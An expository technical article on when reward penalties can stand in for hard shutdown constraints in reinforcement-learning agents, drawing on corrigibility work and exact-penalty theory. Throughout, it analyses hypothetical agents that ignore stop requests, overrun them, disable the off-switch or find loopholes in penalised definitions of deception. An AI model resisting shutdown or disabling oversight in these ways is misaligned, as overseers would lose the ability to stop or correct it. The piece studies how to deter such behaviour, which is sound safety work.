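# When penalty terms can stand in for hard shutdown constraints in trained agents

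## What it means to replace a shutdown rule with a penalty

A shutdown rule governs how an artificial agent behaves when the people in charge of it want it to stop. The simplest version requires the agent to stop on request and not interfere with its off-switch. Many developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. These developers can impose a shutdown rule as a hard constraint, which excludes every way of behaving that breaks the rule, whatever reward it would earn. They can also impose it as a penalty, which subtracts some reward for each violation and lets the agent maximise what remains.

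A penalty is much easier to implement than a hard constraint, because standard training software already maximises a single number. But it subtracts from the reward for a violation instead of prohibiting it, so an agent that maximises reward will commit the violation whenever it gains more than the penalty takes away. Whether the two methods produce the same behaviour therefore depends on the size of the penalty and on many other factors.

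Shutdown rules address the worry that agents may have reason to resist being shut down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argued that under almost any objective an agent can score higher by continuing to run, which gives it an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. Not every agent can act on that incentive. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley) gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as a harmless example because it doesn't know that anyone could turn it off and has no means of stopping them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that the argument needs extra premises, since an agent may have several goals, and some, such as respect for human preferences, can count against resisting. This dispute is about how often agents will resist, but the choice between a constraint and a penalty arises for any agent that might.

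### Agents, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state, regardless of what happened earlier.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its actions. Formally it assigns to each state a probability for every available action. One run under a policy produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their sum with later rewards discounted:

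$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 3.5 to the return. Because both the policy and the environment can be random, the objective is to maximise the expected return, written $J(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$.

### What the rule forbids

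The requirement that an agent "respects shutdown" is too vague to turn into a penalty. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they list four properties of such an agent. It at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

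They then narrow the problem to a single shutdown button and ask what a utility function, the numerical score whose expected value the agent maximises, would have to do:

1. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It must give no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It must give no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring the pressing about.
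4. It must favour building other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise the objective its programmers first wrote down.

Thornley reduces this to three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues goals competently. This version drops the requirements to repair the button, accept modification and build obedient successors. Thorstad loosens the conditions further by replacing the button with a shutdown request of any kind, limiting the rule to specified circumstances, and dropping the ban on causing shutdown. Thorstad drops the ban because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

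These lists combine three kinds of conduct that a penalty has to treat separately. Obedience concerns what the agent does once a shutdown request has arrived. Non-interference concerns whether requests can arrive at all. An agent could obey every request it receives and still prevent any from arriving, by jamming the channel or talking its operators out of pressing the button. The third is not provoking shutdown. If the agent gets more reward from being shut down than from working, it might deliberately do harm to get someone to press the button, as Soares and colleagues observe.

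Thornley's formal setting measures interference and provocation by their effect on the probability that someone presses the button. That probability is $g$ if the agent leaves the button alone (Leave), some $f < g$ if it chooses Prevent, and some $h > g$ if it chooses Cause. His theorems concern when an agent with a preference between the two outcomes will act on it. Obedience plays no part in that choice, because in this setting the agent shuts down at once whenever the button is pressed. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds a similar separation into the objective. Deferring to the human and keeping the switch usable get separate terms, both weighted above task reward, and an agent that switches itself off unasked loses points on the deference term.

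An agent that does nothing can satisfy every prohibition, but it is useless. So a penalty can stand in for a shutdown rule only if it leaves the agent as useful as the rule would have.

### Registering a violation

A violation is any event the rule forbids, such as ignoring an authorised stop request or disabling the switch. Training can punish a violation only if it is detected. A tripwire is a check that detects a violation and triggers a penalty, an alarm or a halt. Other writers use the word more narrowly. LessWrong's wiki entry *Tripwire* covers only mechanisms that detect signs of misalignment and automatically shut the system down, and a Carnegie Endowment essay (2024) applies the term to dangerous capabilities that would call for costly safeguards if they appeared.

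For training, the tripwire's output is a cost signal that equals 1 at each step where a violation occurred and 0 at every other step. The designer must choose whether to keep this signal separate from the reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued for keeping it separate, partly because a designer who folds it into the reward must pick a trade-off without being able to check beforehand which one matches the safety requirement. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may fail to learn anything if it is too severe.

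Soares and colleagues raised a more basic objection to penalty terms. They argued that an agent penalised for deceiving its programmers still gains from any way of misleading them that the definition of deception misses, so it has reason to look for one. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't favour constraints over penalties, because a hard constraint written with the same faulty definition has the same loophole, and the agent has just as much to gain from finding it. The objection counts against adding either one to an agent whose underlying objective favours resistance.

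### The two problems side by side

Let $N(\pi)$ be the expected number of violations in a run under policy $\pi$. The hard shutdown rule asks for

$$\text{the largest } J(\pi) \text{ among policies with } N(\pi) = 0,$$

and the penalty method asks for

$$\text{the largest } J(\pi) - p\,N(\pi) \text{ among all policies,}$$

where $p$ is the penalty coefficient, the amount of reward subtracted per violation. The first is a special case of a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises return while its expected cost stays under a limit. That limit is the risk budget, and a strict shutdown rule sets it to zero.

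Setting a budget of zero for the average number of violations is equivalent to banning them. A count of violations is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the probability of any violation is zero. Similarly, *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a controller in a deterministic system is safe exactly when its risk, a discounted measure of failure, is zero.

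Once a safety constraint allows even a small positive budget for violations, its different formulations are no longer equivalent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, including limits on expected cost, limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and limits that must hold with probability one. Keeping the expected number of violations below some level $\delta$ also keeps the probability of any violation below $\delta$, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost function based on this fact. The converse is false, since a policy that commits five violations in one run out of a hundred, and none in the others, has a violation probability of 1% but an expected count of 0.05.

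Damage can also vary widely between runs even when the average stays within the limit. In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), one action earns a unit of reward and does a unit of damage each time, and the agent can repeat it or leave. If total damage must stay within 5 units with probability one, the best policy does exactly 5 units on every run. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, the best policy repeats the action with probability 5/6 at each step. The average is still 5, but a sixth of runs do no damage and about 16% do 10 units or more. For a shutdown rule, that spread matters more than the mean, because disabling the switch even once may be enough to cause a disaster.

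Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a constraint specifies a level anyone can check afterwards, while a coefficient specifies only the rate at which the constrained quantity trades off against the objective. Lowering the coefficient relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. Their main target is the weighted-sum penalty, which penalizes the constrained quantity itself even when the limit is met. They exempt classical penalty methods that penalize only the excess over the limit (a rectified penalty). With a limit of zero and a count that cannot go negative, the excess is the whole count, so the two penalties are identical. The point about accountability still holds, because testers can refute a claim of "no violations" but have nothing to refute in "$p = 50$".

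### A stop request and ten units of reward

A single decision is enough to show how the two problems relate. An agent receives an authorised stop request. If it complies, it earns no more reward. If it ignores the request, it earns 10 more units of reward, minus the penalty $p$. The hard constraint removes the option of ignoring the request.

Suppose the agent ignores the request with probability $q$, so its expected penalised reward is $q(10 - p)$. An agent that finds the true maximum always ignores the request ($q = 1$) when $p$ is below 10 and always complies ($q = 0$) when $p$ is above 10. At exactly 10, every value of $q$ gives the same expected reward. The agent's behaviour therefore changes abruptly at the threshold. A penalty of 9 deters it no better than a penalty of 0, and raising the penalty further above 10 has no effect.

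The case of $p = 10$ shows why "equivalent" needs more than one meaning. At least three grades are worth keeping apart.

*Weak equivalence* holds when at least one solution of the penalised problem also solves the constrained one. It holds at $p = 10$ because full compliance is optimal. But always ignoring the request is also optimal, so a training algorithm that finds an optimum and has no rule for breaking ties could return either policy.

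*Full equivalence* holds when every solution of the penalised problem also solves the constrained one. Massiani and colleagues require this of what they call a safe value function, whose optimal controllers must all be safe and optimal for the original constrained task. In the example, any $p$ above 10 gives full equivalence.

With a budget of zero, if weak equivalence holds at some coefficient, full equivalence holds at any larger one. Under weak equivalence, the best compliant policy scores at least as well as every violating policy, penalties included. Raising the coefficient by any amount lowers the score of every violating policy without affecting compliant ones, so no violating policy can still tie. The hard part is showing that some finite coefficient achieves weak equivalence, which is the subject of exact-penalty theorems.

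*Approximate compliance* asks for less: violations merely stay below a stated level. A large coefficient buys this under weak assumptions. Let $\pi_0$ be the best policy that never violates. Any policy $\pi$ that scores at least as well as $\pi_0$ in the penalised problem must satisfy

$$N(\pi) \le \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{p}.$$

If violations can never add more than 10 to the return, a coefficient of 1,000 keeps the expected number of violations at 0.01 or less. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of violation and how often the agent has the opportunity to commit one. An agent that ignores one stop request in a hundred will ignore about a hundred out of 10,000. Operators may be able to repeat an ignored request, but they may be unable to stop the agent once it has disabled the switch.

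The example has a clear threshold of 10 because it makes many simplifying assumptions. The agent makes one decision, the penalty is immediate, and the designer knows the most reward the agent can earn by disobeying. No violations are tolerated. The agent cannot affect whether the shutdown request comes, and the tripwire detects every violation. Training reaches the exact optimum and covers every situation the agent will meet. Later sections change these assumptions one at a time.

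## Exact penalties: when a finite coefficient is enough

The agent in the last example could only comply with a stop request or ignore it, and any penalty above 10 worked as well as a ban. But many violations come in degrees. An agent told to stop might run on for a second or for an hour. If it can make a violation as small as it likes, even a large coefficient may not bring the violation to zero, depending on the shape of the penalty. Optimisation theorists call a penalty exact if some finite coefficient gives the same solutions as the hard constraint, and they have studied the conditions for exactness since the 1960s.

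### Overrunning a stop

Suppose that after being told to stop, the agent can still complete a fraction $x$ of its remaining work, from $x = 0$ (it stops at once) to $x = 1$ (it finishes the job). It earns a reward of $10x$ for this work. The shutdown rule requires $x = 0$.

Under a linear penalty $px$ the agent's total is $(10 - p)x$, so the threshold is 10, as before.

A designer might prefer a quadratic penalty, $px^2$. It penalizes short overruns lightly and long ones heavily, and its smoothness suits the gradient methods that train neural networks. The total is now $10x - px^2$, with slope $10 - 2px$. If $p$ is 5 or less, the total rises until $x = 1$ and the agent finishes the job. If $p$ is above 5, the total peaks at $x = 5/p$. A coefficient of 100 therefore leaves an overrun of 5%, and a coefficient of 1,000 leaves 0.5%, but no finite coefficient eliminates the overrun completely.

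The problem is at the very start of the overrun, where the agent earns 10 per unit of $x$ but the slope of the quadratic penalty is zero, whatever $p$ is. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) gives the general argument. A penalty term is never negative and equals zero at every compliant option, so every compliant option minimizes it. If the term is smooth, its slope there is zero, and multiplying by a coefficient leaves it at zero. The compliant solution then remains optimal only if the agent had no incentive to move away from it even without the penalty. An exact penalty therefore usually has a kink at the boundary, as $p\max(0, x)$ does.

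Burke (1991) notes in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* that kinks in the penalty function can prevent an algorithm from converging quickly near the solution, and that using exact penalties in algorithms was still controversial for this reason.

### The theorem for convex problems

The classical guarantee covers convex problems. The agent chooses an option $x$ from a closed, bounded set $X$, and any mixture of two options in $X$ is also in $X$. Its return $f(x)$ is continuous and concave, so a mixture's return is at least the weighted average of the two options' returns. Its cost $g(x)$ is continuous and convex, so a mixture's cost is at most the weighted average of their costs. The rule limits the cost to $b$. Finally, Slater's condition requires a strictly feasible option $x_0$, one with $g(x_0) < b$.

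Let $x^*$ be a best option within the limit, and let $\lambda^*$ be the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable return improves as the limit loosens slightly.

**Theorem.** For every coefficient $p > \lambda^*$, the options that maximise

$$f(x) - p\max(0,\, g(x) - b)$$

over all of $X$ are exactly the options that maximise $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) \le b$.

The proof takes four steps.

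1. Let $v(t)$ be the best return available when the limit is $b + t$, so that $v(0) = f(x^*)$. This function is concave. If one option is best under one limit and another is best under a second limit, their even mixture costs at most the average of the two limits and earns at least the average of the two returns. The same holds for uneven mixtures.
2. Because $x_0$ leaves room to spare, $v$ has values for slightly negative $t$ as well as for positive $t$. A concave function with values on both sides of zero has a finite slope there, and the straight line through $v(0)$ with that slope lies on or above the whole function. Hence $v(t) \le v(0) + \lambda^* t$ for every $t$ at which $v$ has a value.
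3. Take any option $x$ that exceeds the limit by some $e > 0$. It earns at most $v(e)$, which is at most $v(0) + \lambda^* e$. After the penalty $pe$ it keeps at most $v(0) - (p - \lambda^*)e$, which is less than $v(0)$.
4. The option $x^*$ pays no penalty and keeps $v(0)$, so it beats every violating option. Compliant options pay nothing either, so their ranking is the same as before, and the two problems have the same solutions.

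If $p$ equals $\lambda^*$, step 3 shows only that no violating option does better than $x^*$. One might still tie with it, so in this case the theorem gives only weak equivalence.

The designer rarely knows $\lambda^*$ in advance, but the strictly feasible option gives a bound on it. Let $s = b - g(x_0)$ be the room that $x_0$ leaves. Putting $t = -s$ into step 2 gives

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{f(x^*) - f(x_0)}{s}.$$

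For example, suppose operators tolerate an overrun of up to 0.1, and an overrun of $x$ earns $10x - 5x^2$, which has diminishing returns. The best compliant overrun is 0.1, which earns 0.95. Stopping at once earns nothing and is 0.1 below the limit, so the multiplier is at most 0.95/0.1 = 9.5. The actual multiplier is 9, the slope of the gain at 0.1. A coefficient of 9.5 is slightly larger than necessary, but the designer could find it without solving for the multiplier.

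Burke traces the idea to the "big-M" method of linear programming and dates the general theory from papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967, both on convex problems. Eremin derived his threshold from the multiplier, while Zangwill started from a strictly feasible point and got the ratio above with 1 added to the numerator. In 1975 Bertsekas worked out which shapes of penalty are exact in convex problems. The penalty's slope at the boundary must be at least the multiplier, and if it is strictly larger, the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions. A quadratic penalty has slope zero there, so it is not exact when the multiplier is positive. Pietrzykowski proved a version for non-convex problems in 1969, and Han and Mangasarian relaxed its conditions in 1979, but both results hold only near a strict local solution.

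Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, use the convex theorem to justify adding a rectified penalty to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They prove that each training update, in an idealised convex form, has the same solutions with the penalty as with the hard constraint. They trained agents for 10 million steps on each of eight simulated control tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The final average cost was below the limit on six tasks, but it was 38 on one of the other two and about 53 on the other. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the exact maximiser of a convex problem, and the real updates were approximate steps on a neural network with costs estimated from samples.

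### Calmness: small violations must bring small gains

The theorem doesn't cover the strict shutdown rule. An overrun can't be negative, so a limit of zero leaves no strictly feasible option, and step 2 of the proof fails. Then $v$ is defined only for $t \ge 0$, and its slope at zero could be infinite.

It is finite when the gain is $10x$, and the rest of the proof holds with 10 in place of $\lambda^*$. Bertsekas and Koksal (2000) prove a general result of this kind in *Enhanced Optimality Conditions and Exact Penalty Functions*. If the objective is smooth, linear constraints admit an exact penalty, at least near a strict local optimum, even when no option is strictly feasible.

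Now suppose the gain is $10\sqrt{x}$, so the first 1% of the overrun earns a tenth of everything the agent could gain. This might happen if the agent could use the first instant after a stop request to send off a nearly finished piece of work. Under a linear penalty, the total is $10\sqrt{x} - px$, with slope $5/\sqrt{x} - p$. For $p$ above 5, the total peaks at $x = 25/p^2$, which is above zero however large $p$ is.

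| Coefficient $p$ | Overrun with gain $10x$, penalty $px$ | Overrun with gain $10x$, penalty $px^2$ | Overrun with gain $10\sqrt{x}$, penalty $px$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.000025 |

The last two columns describe the same problem in different units. If $y = \sqrt{x}$, a gain of $10\sqrt{x}$ with penalty $px$ becomes a gain of $10y$ with penalty $py^2$. The overruns in the last column are much smaller numbers than those in the column before it, but the agent gains the same amount from them, $50/p$ before the penalty. So whether a penalty is steep enough depends on how steep the gain is.

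The condition that separates the cases is calmness. Call the extra return that a violating option earns over the best compliant option its gain. A problem is calm at the solution $x^*$ if there is a constant $K$ such that, for every option near $x^*$ that exceeds the limit by $e$,

$$\text{gain} \le K e.$$

Rockafellar formulated the idea of calmness, and Clarke first published it, showing that a calm problem has a finite exact coefficient locally. Burke (1991), in *Calmness and Exact Penalization*, proved the converse and showed that the constants match, so the problem is calm with constant $K$ exactly when $x^*$ is a local optimum of the penalised problem for every coefficient of $K$ or more. Dolgopolik expresses the smallest such coefficient as a limit, the largest value that the ratio of the gain to the size of the violation tends to as the violating option approaches $x^*$. If that value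 is infinite, no finite coefficient works. For an overrun of $x$, a gain of $10x$ gives a ratio that is always 10, while a gain of $10\sqrt{x}$ gives a ratio of $10/\sqrt{x}$, which grows without bound as the overrun shrinks.

Burke proves that in finite-dimensional problems, under mild conditions, calmness holds at limits arbitrarily close to any given one, so where it fails, a designer can often restore it by moving the limit slightly. With the gain $10\sqrt{x}$, a finite coefficient works at every positive limit $b$, but it must exceed $5/\sqrt{b}$, which is 50 for a tolerated overrun of 1% and 500 for one of 0.01%. No coefficient works at a limit of zero, which is the limit a strict shutdown rule sets.

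Another remedy is to change how the penalty measures the violation. With a gain of $10\sqrt{x}$, the penalty $p\sqrt{x}$ is exact for every $p$ above 10. Jiao, Pham and Nguyen (2025), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Optimization with Unbounded Constraint Sets*, show that this approach works for a wide class of problems. Raising the violation to some power between 0 and 1 gives an exact penalty if the return has an upper bound, finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe both the return and the violation, and the gain shrinks to zero whenever the violation does. The designer still has to find a suitable power, and a penalty like $p\sqrt{x}$ becomes infinitely steep near zero, which causes problems for gradient methods.

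A simpler option is to apply a fixed penalty to any overrun, however short. A penalty above 10 deters the agent whether the gain is $10x$ or $10\sqrt{x}$, because neither exceeds 10. This is a reason to count shutdown violations instead of grading them by severity. If violations are counted, the agent can reduce its expected penalty only by violating less often, and its expected gain and expected penalty both scale with the probability $q$ of a violation. The ratio of gain to penalty therefore stays finite as long as a single violation can bring only a limited gain. However, the tripwire has to register even the briefest overrun.

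### Charging for the total or only for the excess

The theorem uses rectified penalties, which apply only to cost above the limit. A weighted-sum penalty, which also applies to cost within the limit, can behave very differently when the limit is above zero.

With the same tolerated overrun of 0.1 and a gain of $10x - 5x^2$, a rectified penalty gives an overrun of exactly 0.1 for every coefficient above 9. A weighted-sum penalty gives $x = 1 - p/10$ for coefficients up to 10, which equals 0.1 only at $p = 9$. At $p = 8$ the agent overruns by 0.2, and at $p = 9.5$ it overruns by 0.05, leaving half of its allowance unused. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in convex problems a weighted sum can recover the constrained solution if its coefficient equals the multiplier. The designer therefore has to set a weighted sum's coefficient to exactly that value, whereas a rectified penalty works with any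 coefficient above it.

In non-convex problems there may be no such number. Their example minimises $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ lies between 0 and $\pi/2$ and $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Because this is a minimisation, the method adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. Increasing $x$ lowers $\cos x$ and raises $\sin x$, so the solution is the largest $x$ that the limit allows, $x^* = \arcsin\varepsilon$. The multiplier there is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the solution is $x^* \approx 0.64$, where $\cos x^* = 0.8$, and the multiplier is 0.75.

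The weighted sum is $\cos x + c\sin x$. Its second derivative, $-\cos x - c\sin x$, is negative inside the interval, so its minimum is at an endpoint. The sum equals 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. For $c$ below 1, the minimiser is $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit as badly as possible. For $c$ above 1, it is 0, which gives up all the benefit the limit would have allowed. At $c = 1$ both endpoints are minimisers, so no coefficient gives $x^*$.

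Setting $c$ to the multiplier, 0.75, doesn't help either. The weighted sum has zero slope at $x^*$, but it peaks there. Its value is 1.25, compared with 1 at the left end of the interval and 0.75 at the right, so the correct answer is the worst point in the interval.

### Why the local multiplier can be too small

A rectified penalty does recover $x^*$ in this example, but only if the coefficient is larger than the multiplier. We can find how much larger from a theorem by Jiao and colleagues that does not require convexity. By this theorem, a penalty is exact if and only if some constant times the violation is at least as large as the gain at *every* option, however far from the solution. Any coefficient above that constant then gives the same solutions as the hard constraint.

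For the cosine example, the gain at a violating $x$ is $\cos x^* - \cos x$, and the violation is $\sin x - \sin x^*$. Standard identities for differences of sines and cosines turn their ratio into

$$\frac{\cos x^* - \cos x}{\sin x - \sin x^*} = \tan\frac{x + x^*}{2}.$$

This ratio rises steadily with $x$. Close to the solution it is $\tan x^* = \varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$, which is the multiplier. It is largest at the far end, $x = \pi/2$, where $\cos x = 0$ and $\sin x = 1$:

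$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}}{1-\varepsilon} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

A rectified penalty therefore recovers $x^*$ as the only solution for every coefficient above $\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.6$ that threshold is 2. The gain at the far end is 0.8 and the violation is 0.4, so the penalty there exceeds the gain only if the coefficient is above 2.

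With a coefficient between 0.75 and 2, $x^*$ is a local optimum but not the global one. At a coefficient of 1, for instance, $x^*$ scores 0.8 and the far end scores 0.4 with the penalty included, where lower is better. A training run that starts near $x^*$ and takes small steps may well settle there, and its designer could easily conclude that the penalty works. A run that explores more widely would find the large violation and settle there instead.

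In a convex problem this can't happen. Since $v$ is concave, the gain per unit of violation is highest for the smallest violations, so a coefficient that deters those deters all the others. In the cosine example, the gain per unit is lowest for the smallest violations. The gap between the multiplier and the threshold is most misleading at the strict limit, $\varepsilon = 0$, where the multiplier is 0 and the threshold is 1. A designer who tested only tiny violations would conclude that the agent needed no penalty.

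Shutdown violations could easily have this structure, because half-finished work is often worth little. Suppose a partial overrun earns $10x$ as before, but finishing the job ($x = 1$) earns 50. A linear penalty with a coefficient of 20 makes every partial overrun a net loss, but finishing the job still yields a net gain of 30. The threshold is 50, and tests with short delays would not reveal it. Disabling the switch may differ from a brief delay in the same way, since it secures the reward for the rest of the run.

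Clarke found a bound on the coefficient that doesn't depend on the multiplier. Suppose that moving from one option to another at distance $d$ never changes the return by more than $Kd$. An agent at distance $d$ from the nearest compliant option then gets at most $Kd$ more return than it would there, so a penalty of more than $K$ per unit of distance always outweighs the gain. The argument needs neither convexity nor a strictly feasible option, and it holds globally. In the cosine example, the slope of $\cos x$ never exceeds 1 in size, so any coefficient above 1 works if the penalty is proportional to the distance $x - x^*$. The penalty on $\sin x$ needs a coefficient of 2 because $\sin x$ flattens out towards $\pi/2$ and so penalizes the largest violations too little.

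A tripwire, however, registers only that a violation occurred, not how far the policy is from the nearest compliant one. The designer of an agent that acts over many steps therefore has to work out how much return a violation could bring.

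## How large the penalty must be for an agent acting over time

A tripwire registers a violation at one moment, but the agent may benefit from it for the rest of the run. The penalty can also arrive long after the act that made the violation inevitable. Both effects raise the penalty coefficient a designer needs, and the second can raise it enormously.

### The threshold in a finite problem

Suppose the environment has finitely many states and actions, and at least one policy never commits a violation. As before, $\pi_0$ is the best such policy.

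In training, the penalty is part of the reward, so the discount factor applies to it too. A violation at step $t$ lowers the score, measured from the start of the run, by only $p\gamma^t$. Let $N_\gamma(\pi)$ be the expected number of violations, each weighted by $\gamma^t$. It is zero exactly when $N(\pi)$ is zero, so the weighting doesn't change which policies are violation-free. A policy's penalised score is $J(\pi) - p\,N_\gamma(\pi)$.

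Take first the deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. A violating policy $\pi$ of this kind scores less than $\pi_0$ exactly when

$$p > \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{N_\gamma(\pi)}.$$

The right-hand side is the policy's extra return per expected violation. Let $p^*$ be the largest such ratio among all violating deterministic policies. Any coefficient above $p^*$ makes all of these policies score worse than $\pi_0$, while a coefficient below $p^*$ leaves at least one that scores better. If $\pi_0$ has a higher return than every violating policy, all the ratios are negative and the agent needs no penalty.

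The threshold is the largest of finitely many ratios, one for each violating deterministic policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, there are $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, or about a million. Each violating policy has a positive $N_\gamma(\pi)$, so every ratio is finite, and therefore the threshold is too.

Allowing random policies doesn't change how large the penalty must be. In a finite discounted problem, a random policy's return and violation count are weighted averages of those of deterministic policies, with the same weights for both. A random policy that sometimes violates must put weight on at least one violating deterministic policy, which pulls its score below that of $\pi_0$. The problem with a gain like $10\sqrt{x}$ therefore cannot arise.

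*Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II* (Dolgopolik, 2020) proves more generally that a finite penalty coefficient is enough if every option either complies or violates the constraint by at least some fixed amount, and if the penalised objective is bounded for some value of the coefficient.

A finite penalty may still have to be large. Suppose a shortcut earns one extra unit of reward and has a one in a thousand chance of disabling the off-switch. The ratio of the gain to the probability of a violation is 1,000, so the penalty must exceed 1,000 to deter the agent. A penalty of 500 lowers the agent's expected reward by only half a unit, so the agent still takes the shortcut.

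Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study a finite problem close to shutdown. At each step an agent either acts on its own or asks, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the agent's action or switch the agent off. In one version both players receive the same reward, made up only of penalties, with a large one for each unsafe action and small ones for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati first impose safety as a hard constraint, then show that a large enough penalty for unsafe actions gives the same solution under a mild extra condition.

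In the gridworld experiment, the penalty for an unsafe action was 50. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1, and every step added 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, these smaller penalties total at most 0.25/0.01 = 25, so the players could avoid no more than 25 by being unsafe. Left to itself, the agent walked straight into lava. Because the violation was early and practically certain, a penalty of 50 was more than enough, and the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations. If the policy had hit lava only one time in ten, the average penalty would have been at most 5, which might have been too small.

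### Safe states, doomed states and failures

Nobody can list every policy of a realistic agent, so a designer needs a penalty threshold that depends on quantities they can estimate. Massiani and colleagues derive one for deterministic systems in which the agent must never enter a set of failure states.

Failure can become unavoidable before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that is too close to a pedestrian for the driver to prevent a collision by braking or any other action. Massiani and colleagues define the viability kernel as the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. From any state outside it, the agent will fail within finite time whatever it does.

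For a shutdown rule, failure might be the moment when an operator presses the switch and nothing happens. If the agent disables the switch beyond repair and someone is going to press it, the agent is in a doomed state from the moment it disables the switch.

Let $V(x)$ be the best return from a viable state $x$ among policies that never fail, and let $V_p(x)$ be the best penalised return from $x$ among all policies. The condition for safety compares the best that can happen outside the kernel with the worst that can happen inside it:

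$$R_{\text{out}} + \gamma \sup_{\text{doomed}} V_p \;<\; R_{\text{in}} + \gamma \inf_{\text{viable}} V.$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is the largest reward for any step that ends outside the kernel, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the smallest reward for any step that stays inside it. The left side bounds what the agent can get by leaving, and the right side bounds what it gets by staying.

To see why this is enough, suppose a policy leaves the kernel at some step. Another policy can copy it up to that step and then act safely forever, because the state is still viable. Both earn the same rewards before that step. From then on, the first earns at most the left side and the second at least the right side, so leaving is never optimal. Safe policies incur no penalty, so the best policy in the penalised problem is also the best in the constrained one.

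A large enough penalty makes the condition hold. Let $T$ be the longest time for which an agent in a doomed state can put off failure, and let $R$ be the largest reward available in doomed states. The agent collects at most $R$ on each of $T + 1$ steps, and the penalty reaches it after at most $T$ steps, so

$$\sup_{\text{doomed}} V_p \le R\,\frac{1 - \gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - p\,\gamma^{T}.$$

Putting this bound into the condition and solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

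$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - \inf_{\text{viable}} V\right].$$

Larger penalties do not harm the exact optimum, as with any rule that tolerates no violations. This follows from the condition, because $p$ appears only on the left side, through $V_p$, and raising $p$ never increases that side.

### How delay multiplies the penalty

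Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the worst constrained value is 0. If failure is immediate, $T = 0$ and the threshold is $1 + 1/0.9$, or about 2.1. If the agent can delay failure for 10 steps, the bracket rises to about 8, and dividing it by $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ gives a threshold of about 23. At 50 steps, the bracket is about 11 and the divisor is about 0.005, so the threshold is roughly 2,150.

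| Longest delay before failure | Threshold with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Threshold with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 steps | 23 | 13 |
| 50 steps | 2,150 | 68 |
| 100 steps | 418,000 | 177 |

The threshold grows mostly because its divisor, the discounted weight of the penalty, shrinks with delay. When $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward an agent can collect before failing levels off, because discounting limits it to 10. Each step of delay removes another tenth of the penalty's remaining weight, and the designer has to divide $p$ by 0.9 to compensate. This effect alone doubles the threshold every 6.6 steps.

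Thomas and colleagues found almost the same threshold with a different penalty. Their agent stays in the unsafe state forever and pays $C$ at every step. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and the violation comes within $H$ steps of the unsafe action, they show that the agent acts safely when

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With one step to leave the safe region and 50 more before failure, $C$ must exceed about 214.6. Applying that penalty at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of 2,146, compared with 2,147 from the formula above.

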